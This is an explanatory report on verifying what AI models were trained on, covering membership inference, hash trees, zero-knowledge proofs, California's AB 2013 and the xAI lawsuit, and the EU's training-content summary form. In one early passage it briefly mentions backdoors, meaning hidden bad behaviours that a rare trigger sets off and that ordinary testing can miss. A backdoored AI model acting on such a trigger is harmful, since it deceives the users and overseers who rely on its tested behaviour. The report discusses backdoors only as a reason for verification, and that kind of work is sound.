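# Verifying what AI models were trained on: laws, proofs and lessons from drug tracing

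## What a claim about training data says, and what checking it requires

An AI model's training data is the material a developer uses to build it, such as web pages, books, images, recordings and computer code. A training program works through this material and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compresses the data into the weights, and *DebugLM* (2026) notes that the explicit link to the data then disappears. Nobody can read a list of sources from the weights, so outsiders depend on what the developer tells them. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some information about their training data.

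Developers train a model in stages, using different data in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully selected set, such as good answers that people wrote to sample questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the data in this stage is therefore created during the run. At any stage, the developer can also add synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Training on this text passes on some of what those models learned from their own training data.

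Current models draw on all of this. OpenAI's published summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra describes a multilingual mixture of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text, and reports more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A claim that covers only pretraining can therefore miss a good deal. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

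What people need to know about training data depends on why they want to know. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches each purpose to the least information that would serve it. Someone who wants to avoid products built on personal data needs only a general statement, provided it is true. Someone who wants to know whether her own records or her novel were used needs to be able to ask about them specifically, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer such queries. An auditor judging whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole set. Buyers who compare test scores need to know whether the test questions were in the training data.

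Knowing what a model was trained on also helps regulators decide what to test. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives the example of an auditor who can target tests better after learning that a developer trained on texts about writing cyber-exploits. A downstream user, such as a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for its own product, worries about backdoors, which are bad behaviours that a rare trigger sets off and that ordinary testing may miss. Developers, however, have their own interest in keeping training data secret. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes this secrecy to business goals and the fear of losing know-how to others.

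### Disclosure, attestation, audit and proof

A disclosure is a statement that the developer publishes, whether or not anyone has checked it. The summaries above are disclosures. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) dates its web crawling from March 2024 to July 2026. It also writes that the crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", which is so broad that it is hard to imagine evidence that would contradict it.

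An attestation adds a signature to a statement and makes someone answerable for it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes how this could work. The developer records the datasets with their versions and digital fingerprints, the sampling rules, the code and the settings, then signs the document and ties it to the fingerprint of the exact weights file. A buyer can then confirm that the claims belong to the file on the buyer's own disk and not to another file of the same name. Tan and colleagues observe that developers rarely tie the document to the weights in this way. The signature also doesn't show that the claims are true, because a developer can sign a false statement.

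In an audit, a qualified outsider examines records, systems and staff to check whether the statement is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing such audits on deep access to non-public information and defines four levels of assurance. The auditor relies on what the company provides at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so an auditor's approval of a training-data claim may still depend partly on the company's word.

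A proof here is a procedure with known odds of error. Choi and colleagues define it for training data roughly as follows. The developer gives the verifier a claimed dataset *D*, the weights and some supporting evidence. If *D* produced the weights, the verifier must accept with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If it did not, the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever computationally feasible method the developer uses to cheat. Both δs must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools do not meet this definition. The tools are heuristics that catch the attacks known so far.

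### Inclusion, exclusion and completeness

What a developer claims about the data comes in three forms, and they differ a great deal in how hard they are to check.

- Inclusion: "We trained this model on the whole of English Wikipedia."
- Exclusion: "We did not train this model on our customers' medical records."
- Completeness: "The 40 datasets on this list are everything we trained on."

An honest developer can support an inclusion claim by pointing to where the data entered the training run. Even inclusion is difficult to show for an outsider who has only the finished model. The usual method, a membership inference attack, looks for signs that the model predicts a text suspiciously well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the accuser has to show how rarely the test would raise a false alarm. That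 requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had been trained without the text, but nobody has that model and training one would cost far too much.

A claim of exclusion is harder to check because it covers the whole training run. The medical records could have gone in at any of a million steps, so evidence about one step doesn't show what happened at the others. The claim also has to define what counts as exclusion, since a developer may leave a novel out and still train on reviews that quote it, on a translation, or on a model's paraphrase. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word although developers had kept those passages out of training, so even a verbatim quotation doesn't prove that a model was trained on the passage.

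A claim that a disclosure is complete rules out all other data, including data that nobody has thought to ask about. Shen and colleagues use two terms from statistics to distinguish precision (the developer really used the data it disclosed) from recall (the developer disclosed all the data it used). They consider recall very difficult to verify unless one already knows which data to test for. Even an accurate record of the data used does not show that no other data was used. Signs in the weights that the model learned from the listed data don't show this either, because, as Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses*, they are just as compatible with extra, undeclared data.

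The less undeclared data a training run uses, the harder it is to detect. Suppose a verifier checks a run by repeating a random 1 percent of its steps. If 500 steps used undeclared data, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent. If only one step did, the chance of missing it is 99 percent. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less computation than the training itself will almost certainly overlook a difference of a few data points. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI projects, therefore covers a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data but does not claim to cover a rule about all of it. Small amounts of undeclared data can still do harm, since the answers to a well-known test fit into a tiny fraction of a modern training set.

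Liu and Sharma's own software is the newest attempt at the problem. It writes a signed entry for every update during training and repeats some updates at random. It slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. A verifier who has the data and the weights can test both which data were used and which were not. A verifier with only the weights can test only whether a given sample, such as an exam question, was left out. A customer who can only send queries can test neither. A sceptic would first question the fast version's assumption that the developer, who controls the machine, cannot forge or alter a scrambled program that runs on it.

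### Four links between the data and the customer

Take a developer who states, "We trained the model you are using only on licensed books." For the customer to be able to rely on this, four things have to be true:

1. The data is what its label says (labelling).
2. The record lists the data (recording).
3. The listed data produced these weights (training).
4. These weights are the ones that answer the customer (serving).

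If a supplier sells a developer pirated books with a forged licence, the label on the training data will be wrong, even though the developer may be innocent. Examining the model's weights will not reveal the forgery. Similarly, Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model cannot show whether the people in its training data agreed to be included. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes an elaborate mathematical proof of training, but acknowledges that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data. Drug tracing has the same weakness, because the paperwork can be in order but describe a different bottle.

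Recording fails if the developer leaves a dataset off the list, either on purpose or because an engineer added it without telling anyone. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, expect innocent omissions to be common because competition and the experimental nature of the work give developers many reasons to under-report how many unplanned changes went into a product.

The central technical problem is proving that the listed data produced the weights. A developer can present a list of licensed books together with weights that came from somewhere else. Repeating the training to compare the results takes as much computation as the original run, and small irregularities in the hardware keep two runs from ending in exactly the same weights. There are also easy ways to cheat. The simplest, which Choi and colleagues mention, is to claim that the run started from the finished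 weights, so that training on the listed data did not need to change them. A good procedure must therefore fix the starting point as well as the data, and must make it infeasible to find a second dataset that leads to the same weights.

Serving fails if an auditor approves one model and the company runs another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models. Of 24 connections tested at three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The fingerprints are probabilistic, and these results don't show that developers swap models on their own customers, but they do show how little customers can see of which model they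 are using.

More rigorous testing from outside has limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports no software method that works reliably against a provider determined to cheat. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests compare a service with one reference set-up of the model, so they also wrongly flag honest providers who change the set-up.

A developer who wants to deceive needs to break only one link and will pick the one where discovery is least likely. If checks would expose fraud in labelling, recording or training 99 times in 100, but fraud in serving only one time in five, the customer can count on only a one in five chance that the deception will be exposed.

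### Hashes, signatures and a tree of four documents

Most technical proposals for checking these links use the same few tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. With SHA-256, a common standard, the hash is 256 bits long regardless of the file's size. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same one.

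This lets a developer commit to a dataset by publishing its hash today while keeping the data secret. If a court orders the developer to produce the data next year, anyone can hash it and see whether it is the same data. But an outsider who suspects that the secret file is a particular novel could hash the novel and compare, so the developer has to mix in a random number, or nonce, before hashing. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) distinguishes the nonce, which hides the contents, from the hash, which binds the developer to them.

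The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, is a commitment to many documents at once that lets the developer reveal them one at a time. Take four documents, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. (Leave the nonces aside.)

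```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA, hB)           hCD = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

The developer publishes only the root. Later, C's author asks whether C is in the set, and the developer answers with two hashes, hD and hAB. The author computes hC from C, combines it with hD to get hCD, and combines hAB with hCD. If the result equals the published root, C is in the set. To fake this for a document outside the set, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. The author can't read A, B or D from the hashes. *Trust but Verify* (2021) explains that adding nonces keeps the author from learning anything about them. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, so a set of four needs two hashes and a set of a billion needs thirty, which take up less than a kilobyte.

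Now suppose the developer also trained on a fifth document, E, a novel it had no right to use, but built the tree from only the other four. Every check on A, B, C and D still succeeds, as it should. No calculation on the root can reveal E, because E was not used to compute it. Publishing the root before training would stop the developer from removing documents from the list after being sued, but not from leaving E out at the start.

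If the developer sorts the documents by their hashes before building the tree, it can prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries between which the document's hash would fall. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes this technique for databases. The developer could thus give E's author a valid proof that E is not in the tree, even though the model was trained on E.

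To rule out E, somebody has to show that training on the dataset with this root produced the weights. One way is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the developer would prove that they know a dataset with this root, and that running this training program on it from this starting point produces these weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds such proofs for a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot, requires that an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, that a developer without such a dataset cannot, and that the verifier learns nothing beyond the published commitments. A developer who had also trained on E would have different weights and could not prove the statement about them.

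The other way is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. It runs an approved program on data that the machine's owner cannot alter during the run, then signs a report of the program, its input and its output. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof the verifier would trust mathematics. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, skilled attackers could probably break current versions of these environments.

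Both methods check only a document's bytes. If document C is a pirated novel that a supplier sold to the developer as a public-domain work, its hash still matches the root, and the proof that it helped to produce the weights is still valid.

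## California's training data disclosure law and the xAI lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), enacted in September 2024, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The developer writes the summary and posts it on its own website, and nobody has to sign it, so in the terms used above it is a disclosure rather than an attestation.

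### Who must publish, and what

The statute, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), broadly defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functions or performance. A ten-person company that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result can therefore be a developer. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), advises companies that materially modify third-party models to check whether the law applies to them.

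Such a company usually can't see what the original developer trained on. The law seems to require it to describe only its own data, since the duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system. A customer who wants to know about all the training data would also have to find the original developer's summary.

The duty reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones, and a developer must post the documentation before each new release or substantial modification. The statute counts testing and validation as training, so data that a developer used only for tests belongs in the summary as well. The summary has to cover twelve topics:

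1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates will do
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
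9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, and systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts national security, military or defence systems that only a federal entity can use, so a commercial chatbot that the Pentagon also buys is not exempt.

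According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of the law required a description of *each* dataset, with its source, purpose and size. The enacted law requires "a high-level summary of the datasets", which a developer can write about the whole collection at once. Individual descriptions would be easier to check, because a list of forty datasets is false if the developer used a forty-first, and an engineer, a supplier or a court might notice the omission. A summary such as "public and licensed data" names no individual datasets, so an omission is much less likely to make it false.

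The statute does not assign anyone to check the summaries, require developers to keep records that would support them, or set a penalty. When the legislature re-enacted the disclosure section during a clean-up of its codes, it kept the same twelve topics and added no checks. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) reproduces the re-enacted section.

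Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful and deceptive business practices. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) names this as the potential route. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. Monitoring can easily show that a summary is missing or lacks detail. To show that a detailed summary is false, the state would need the developer's records, which AB 2013 itself gives it no right to see.

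### What the developers wrote

Developers mostly describe the sources of their data by naming broad kinds. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from third-party partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It covers all of OpenAI's systems in a single page, so readers cannot tell which model used which data. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. Some of the proprietary datasets consist of "synthetic distilled data", but Inflection AI does not name the models that produced it in its answer on sources, so readers cannot investigate what those models were trained on.

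OpenAI gives the size of its training data as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic reports "billions of tokens". Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks that figure is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. He compares it with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 3, released in 2024. The exact factor is a guess, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic's leading models used only a thousandth as many tokens as Meta's. "Billions" is defensible only in the sense that 15 trillion is 15,000 billion.

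The law also requires developers to say whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information. OpenAI says some of its data "may include" it, while Meta and Anthropic say their datasets "may include" it. Anthropic adds "to the extent such information is present", which makes its statement true of any dataset.

No evidence could show that any of these three answers is false. The more definite statements can at least be compared with what is already public, and some of them come out badly:

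- OpenAI writes that it first used its datasets "for systems development in 2021". It had released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, both trained on large collections of text. The date makes sense only if OpenAI means the systems that the law covers, and it doesn't say so.
- Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, its published technical report, for the period of data collection. Johnston looked in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and did not find it.
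- In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Johnston finds only web crawling and commercial deals with third parties in its answer on sources. Nor does the company mention the pirated book collections that came to light in litigation, only that its data "may include" material covered by other people's intellectual property rights.

Johnston also ran Anthropic's document through an AI detector, which classed all of it as machine-written. That is some evidence of how much effort went into the document, but little evidence of whether it is accurate. His suspicion that Anthropic left out audio data is weaker than the point about books, because it rests on Claude having a voice mode, which could run on separate speech software. Anthropic's disclosure is the longest among its peers, and Johnston considers it perhaps the best.

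The facts about the books did not come from AB 2013, and someone who knew only the summaries would have had no reason to ask about the books. Readers can compare public statements with one another, but they can't check them against the training data.

A more specific claim is easier to check. Microsoft had described the data behind its MAI models as "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that the programmer Simon Willison then found Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources listed in Microsoft's own technical paper. Microsoft made its claim while promoting the models, not in a disclosure under AB 2013. If it had written only that its data "may include licensed material", the paper would not have contradicted it. Company lawyers will see this as a reason to keep disclosures vague.

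Other developers will probably copy the vague style. Goodwin observes that many had been waiting for the large companies to go first and will base their own summaries on those. PYMNTS likewise expects compliance to centre on broad descriptions, in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Disclosure was already poor before the law. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers' assessment of how open AI developers are, found in December 2025 that the composition of training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, the index singled out how developers acquire data and the data's characteristics. The index appeared just before the law took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

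### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing even this much. The defendant is Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, and the company asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would protect it while the case goes on. The motion by xAI rests on three parts of the US Constitution.

xAI first argues that the law violates its right to free speech by compelling it to talk about how it builds Grok. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. California would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it.

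xAI also argues that the law takes its property. A trade secret is property that loses its value on publication, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without paying for it. xAI locates the secret in its judgments about which datasets to use and how. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes the example in xAI's complaint: if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly go and acquire it. In its reply brief, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals.

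Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. This is its broadest argument, because a law that is unconstitutionally vague on its face is unconstitutional for everyone, while the speech and property arguments concern the law as applied to xAI.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other disclosures sellers must make to buyers, so a less strict test applies. It argues that the information helps people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. The state also points out that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. In Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state describes transparency to the public as "an important governmental interest".

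District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. On the early record, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to pass than strict scrutiny. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law is constitutional. He later paused the case while xAI appealed.

The appeal drew outside briefs supporting California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test for laws that help accurate product information circulate, and that California's law does not unduly burden xAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed another brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where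 the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the statute requires documentation "including, but not limited to" the twelve topics. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and the duty to disclose remained in force.

xAI's arguments about secrecy and vagueness pull against each other. If a developer can comply by writing "public internet data and third-party material", it gives away nothing that a rival couldn't guess. The secrets are at risk only if California can demand much more than that, and nobody yet knows whether it can. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets about training data but finds it much less clear that a high-level summary would expose any of them.

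xAI's conduct in Europe points the same way. While the appeal was pending, it published a summary under European Union rules. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, and a later version for Grok 4.6 names the company's web crawler and describes its third-party data in general terms. xAI named no private dataset in that description, so it kept back the thing it says rivals would copy. But it evidently found a way to summarise its data without ruin.

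California stresses how little the law demands, but justifies it by what consumers can learn from the summaries. Consumers can learn almost nothing about where a model's biases come from by reading the summaries published so far. If the state required enough detail to be useful, xAI's objections would be stronger.

The xAI lawsuit is about whether California may require training data disclosures at all. Even if the state wins on every point, no one will be responsible for checking whether the disclosures are true.

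### A list of copyrighted works

An illustrator who reads xAI's summary still doesn't know whether Grok was trained on her drawings. A second California bill, AB 412, addressed this problem. The version Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 would let a copyright owner sue a developer that failed to provide the required list of materials or notification. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would allow the owner to recover $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. The Assembly had amended the bill four times by late April.

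It is probably impossible to compile a complete list of this kind for a model trained on much of the web. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something, so nearly every recent web page is a copyrighted work, and most pages do not reliably identify who owns their contents. A developer can record the addresses it crawled but cannot work out who owns every photograph, poem and comment it found there.

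Answering owners who ask about their own work is much easier than compiling a full catalogue. If an author supplies the text of her novel, a developer that kept its training data can search for it without having to work out who owns everything else. Software that looks for overlapping passages would find most copies, but few paraphrases or translations. Impossibility is therefore a good reason not to require a full catalogue, but a poor reason for developers to refuse individual requests.

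Developers have another reason to resist, since confirming that a work is in their training data could provide evidence for a copyright suit. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. He pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press, but those agreements don't help an illustrator with no contract find out whether their work was used.

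Even with a right to ask, she would depend on the answer. A "no" is an exclusion claim, and a penalty for failing to answer does little against a false answer that she has no way to expose.

### Knowing what is in the data, and why

Will Orr goes further, arguing that even with an accurate, detailed account of a dataset's contents, people would know little about why the data is there or how they could contest it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers select pages. Orr cites research showing that such selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. He adds that developers improvise decisions as they build datasets and later write documentation that makes those decisions look orderly and inevitable.

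He is right about bias. Two developers could truthfully list the same forty websites and still produce different models. One might filter out pages with sexual words, and so lose most of the health advice written for gay men, while the other keeps it.

For other purposes, knowing the dataset's contents is enough. The illustrator can learn whether her drawings are in it without knowing the developer's reasons. The dispute over Anthropic's books depended on which books the company had copied and where the copies came from. Orr would point out that the second question is about how the company made the dataset, but it can be answered without knowing the company's motives.

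AB 2013 also provides a small test of Orr's remedy, because it already requires developers to give reasons. They must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. Inflection AI says its datasets further its mission to unite emotional and raw intelligence. OpenAI says it processes its data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". Meta gives more detail, saying it removes duplicates, low-quality content and identifying details, but it doesn't say how it decides what counts as low quality, which Orr would want to see.

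A developer's reasons for filtering a dataset are also harder to verify than the dataset's contents. An auditor with access to the data can search it for a particular novel, but no search will show why an engineer chose a filter's threshold. The best evidence would be records from the time, such as the filter's code, the versions the team rejected and their messages debating it. A developer can quickly make up a rationale for the public, and nobody outside the company could tell it from the real one.

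## The European Union's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU gives them a standard form, whereas California lets them cover its twelve topics in their own words. A European regulator can also demand documents and impose fines. The requirement applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Open-source models are not exempt.

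### Who receives what, and when

Under Article 53 of the Act, the public gets the summary, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request the developer's technical documentation. Companies that build the model into their own products get a separate set of information from the developer. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to keep all these documents consistent.

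The technical documentation is the most detailed. Annex XI of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires it to cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, how many data points there are, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources and biases. For companies that build on the model, Annex XII requires only the type and origin of the data and the methods of curation. A company making software for hospitals could learn that a model's training data included medical forums, but Article 53 gives it no right to see a list of the forums or a sample of the posts. Developers of open-source models can skip both documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

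A company that modifies a model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new model and must publish its own summary. The summary describes only the data the company added, but it must name the original model and link to that model's summary if one exists. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found that Hugging Face had based its SmolLM3-3B on an earlier model without a summary, and could not tell what the law requires in that case.

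The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. They may leave gaps in these summaries if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover the information. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk AI systems, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

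### The form

The European Commission published the form in July 2025, with a notice explaining it. Under the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment. It does not have to cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

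The first part identifies the developer and the model and gives the size of the training data. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have similar boxes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked the top boxes for images and audio. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

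These boxes are so wide that they reveal little. The upper limit of the middle box for text is 10,000 times its lower limit. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens could leave half of them out of its records and still tick the correct box.

The second part covers the sources, and the required detail depends on the kind of source:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
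| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it scraped | The crawlers, their behaviour and dates, the kinds of sites, and the largest sites by name |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it if they are on the market, otherwise a description |
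| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets the developer used for that type of data. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels of 100,000 words each comes to about 27 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name it.

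The line for synthetic data is stricter than anything in California's law. A developer that trains on the output of another company's model must name that model and link to its summary, so readers can see what it was trained on. If the synthetic data came from a model that is not on the market, the developer may also have to describe that model's training data. Otherwise it could train an internal model on sensitive data, use that model to write new text, and declare only the text. The last line of the table includes books that developers scan themselves, as Anthropic did.

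The third part of the form covers copyright and illegal content. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out. The developer describes how it respects these opt-outs and, in general terms, how it removes illegal material such as child sexual abuse images.

### A corpus scraped from 1,000 sites

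A developer must list the top 10 percent of all domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

Suppose a developer trains on text that it scraped from 1,000 sites. The second-largest site supplied half as much text as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on down to the thousandth. A large company would have to name the 100 largest sites, which supplied about 69 percent of the text, but not the other 900. A small firm with the same corpus would have to name only the 50 largest, which supplied about 60 percent.

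The list covers more of the corpus when some sites supply much more content than others. If all 1,000 sites had supplied the same amount, the 100 named would cover only 10 percent. The gap between what large and small firms must list widens as the corpus grows. With 10 million sites, a large company would have to name a million and a small firm only a thousand.

MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The form refers to the top 10 percent "of all domain names", which fits the first reading much better than one covering only the sites that supply the top 10 percent of the *content*. Under that alternative reading, listing one name would be enough in the example, because the largest site alone supplied 13 percent.

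The list of 100 names need not include any pages, works or amounts. It gives only domain names such as "example.com", so a thousand illustrators who show their work on one portfolio site would share a single entry. An illustrator's own small site would almost certainly be among the unnamed 900. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular site, but this is voluntary.

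The rule also covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. A developer that downloads the same pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, can name the archive instead of listing sites. If it also gave the version, anyone could look up which pages that version contains. Most developers leave the version out, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

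That omission matters because the list of sites is one of the few parts of the form that outsiders could test. Website owners keep their own logs of visits, which the developer doesn't control. An owner whose site sent a named crawler a huge amount of text could ask why a much smaller site was on the list and theirs was not. The logs wouldn't prove that the developer trained on the site, since it may collect pages and then filter them out before training, but they would give the regulator a specific question to ask. The lab found that Mistral and some others didn't name their crawlers, which makes it harder for owners to block those crawlers.

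### Trade secrets and rights holders

When the Act was new, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets". The Act requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and it tells the Commission to take account of trade secrets. The Commission therefore asks for more detail where it thinks outsiders need it to use their rights, but not for the exact mix of sources, which a rival could copy.

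It justifies asking so little about licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders signed the licences and so already know. This reasoning works for a newspaper that made a deal with OpenAI, but less well for a novelist whose publisher sold rights to a data broker, who then licensed a bundle of thousands of books to a developer. She may never have heard of the deal, and she will learn from the form only that the developer licensed some text.

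Open Future, a civil society group that had proposed its own design for the form, welcomed the range of data it covers. But in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group objected that the Commission watered down much of the detail and replaced precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges. The 3 percent threshold and the boxes for size support this objection.

Developers worry about revealing too much to rivals. xAI, which had already raised this objection in California, signed the security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice but not the transparency chapter. The objection is strongest against the list of scraped sites because, although the web is open to everyone, a ranked selection of the sites that passed a developer's filters would show a rival which ones it found worth keeping. It is much weaker against naming a crawler or the version of a public archive.

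A recent case shows how little evidence rights holders have about what a model was trained on. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions, two of them about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which advises the court but doesn't bind it, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, though he discussed them anyway. A list of scraped sites might have supplied the evidence, but only if the publisher's sites had been large enough to appear on it.

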